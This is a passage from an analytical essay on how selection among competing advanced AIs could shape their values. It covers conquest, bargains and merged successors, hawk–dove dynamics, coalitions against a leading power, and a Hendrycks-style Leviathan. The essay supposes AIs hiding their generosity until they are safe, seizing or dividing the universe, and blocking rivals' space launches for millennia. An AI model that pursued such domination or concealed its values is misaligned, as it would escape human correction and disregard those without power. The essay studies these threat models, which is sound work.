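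The winner would probably have little concern for beings that cannot help it. The agents that saved fish left nine copies for every ten left by other agents. If that continued, their share of the population would fall from 50 per cent to 11 per cent after 20 generations, and to about half a per cent after 50. A winner that emerged at that point could easily save the fish, but it probably wouldn't want to. Assadi makes the general point that competition can change what the competitors value. If someone later gains the power to stop the competition, they will choose a future according to values that it has already altered.

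The exceptions would be agents that had postponed their generosity until they were safe, and nobody could have identified them beforehand by their behaviour.

Victory could affect the conqueror's unity and its hostility differently. If its members were copies that it regularly reset to one original, their unity would not depend on having an enemy. If they had cooperated mainly because they feared outsiders, they might start to compete with each other once the outsiders were gone. Hostility might fade after the victory if it had only been a means of winning. But if the conqueror had come to value domination for its own sake, it would go on dominating whoever remained. Selection before the victory would have favored neither motive over the other, because both led to the same wars.

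### Merger by agreement

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared, so rivals may do better by agreeing on a division. Millidge suggests that advanced AIs could divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. If an agent with 10 per cent of the power cares about fish, it could use a tenth of the resources to save them, whereas the fish might get nothing if another agent conquered everything.

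Bargaining could give the fish more than this. An agent that cares only about rivers could trade its share of distant galaxies for the protection of every river on Earth. But the fish have no share to trade, so this works only if an agent that cares about them survives until the bargain.

An early bargain therefore protects values that slow an agent's growth better than a late one does. If the generous agent and its faster-growing rival divide everything according to their power after ten periods, the generous agent gets 48 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if they wait 100 periods. An agent that expects such a division also has a reason to be less generous beforehand, because whatever it gives away permanently reduces its share.

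Even a bargain that would benefit everyone can fail. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40. But the larger share would make the first country stronger, and it could then make new demands. The second country might prefer to fight while it still has a 40 per cent chance. In other cases, the two sides may disagree about the odds, because a country may be unable to prove its strength without revealing how it could be defeated.

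AIs might jointly build a successor with an agreed mixture of their goals and hand all their power to it. It would have as much reason to protect that mixture as a single winner would have to protect its own goals. If the AIs stayed separate and only signed a treaty, the agreement would last as long as no party became strong enough to break it.

States could also merge gradually. Assadi notes that international bodies now rely mostly on weak incentives. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those it believes are building weapons. If such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government. He adds that the push for unification might come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which empire would unite the Middle East and North Africa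 would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines, and missed the rise of Islam.

### Why many powers might last

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and perhaps none ever will. Selection itself can preserve variety if a type does better when it is rare, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. The standard example is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price.

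Suppose pairs of agents compete for contracts worth 4 units. Hawks always fight, and when two hawks meet, the winner takes the contract and the loser loses 10 units. Doves give way to hawks and split the contract with other doves. A hawk averages −3 against another hawk and gains 4 from a dove, while a dove gets nothing from a hawk and 2 from another dove. When 10 per cent of agents are hawks, hawks average 3.3 units and doves 1.8, so hawks spread. When 90 per cent are hawks, hawks lose 2.3 units on average and doves gain 0.2, so doves spread. The population settles at 40 per cent hawks, where both types average 1.2.

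This keeps several dispositions in the population, but not necessarily several independent powers, since one owner could run all the hawks and all the doves. Frequency dependence can also push a population toward uniformity, since tit-for-tat players do better when they are common.

Coalitions protect independence more directly. Suppose one agent holds 40 per cent of all power, six others hold 10 per cent each, and the side with more power wins. The leader can defeat any one of the six, but together they have 60 per cent and can defeat the leader. A coalition needs at least five of them to win, because four only match the leader. If one of the six joins the leader, each side has 50 per cent, and if two join, the leader wins.

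The coalition therefore has a free-rider problem. One member can stay out of the fight and still benefit from the victory, but if two stay out, the coalition loses. The coalition also has to act in time. If the leader grows by 10 per cent a period and the others by 9 per cent, the leader will hold more than half of all power after 45 periods. If the leader grows by 20 per cent and the others still grow by 9 per cent, it will take only five periods.

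Millidge bases his case for coalitions partly on multiplayer strategy games about building empires. A player with more land can usually support more soldiers and so conquer more land, yet the leader often doesn't win, because the other players anticipate this and unite. In his experience, the players usually end up in two alliances of nearly equal strength. He concedes that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history, since players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. AIs would also be able to communicate instantly, but a leader could use this to make private offers to members of the coalition.

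Security measures also make it more likely that many powers will survive. Millidge points out that defences against a dangerous AI would also stop a well-meaning one from disarming its dangerous rivals. But one power might still gain a lasting advantage in space. If it could stop the others from launching probes, it might claim nearly everything beyond Earth without defeating them here. It might have to keep blocking their launches for thousands or even millions of years, until its distant colonies were too well established to dislodge.

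As long as several powers compete, selection could still eliminate any of their dispositions. Each power has reason to keep its promises to the others, because it may need allies, and to avoid open aggression, which would give the others a reason to unite. Humans might benefit if two alliances were so evenly matched that even a weak partner could tip the balance, but fish would not, because they have no power to contribute.

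A lasting balance would also weaken group selection. If seven powers survive indefinitely, none replaces another, so their members' altruism can't spread that way. Free riders could still spread inside each power unless that power controlled what it copied.

### Hendrycks's Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan", a body of AI agents that together restrain selfish ones. This arrangement falls between a singleton and open competition. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state strong enough to keep its subjects at peace.

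A Leviathan could give each agent a reason to cooperate by fining those who refuse to help. If refusing saves an agent 1 unit and the Leviathan catches a fifth of those who refuse, any fine above 5 units makes helping the better choice. It could protect the fish in the same way if its rules covered them. But many agents might obey only from fear of the fine and go back to refusing if enforcement stopped.

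The Leviathan's own members would need policing too. Catching offenders uses resources, so a member that left this work to the others would gain an advantage over them.

If the Leviathan instead grew so strong that nobody could challenge it, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. No outside power could then correct its rules, so any protection for humans or animals would have to be put in place while people could still choose its members and what they enforce.
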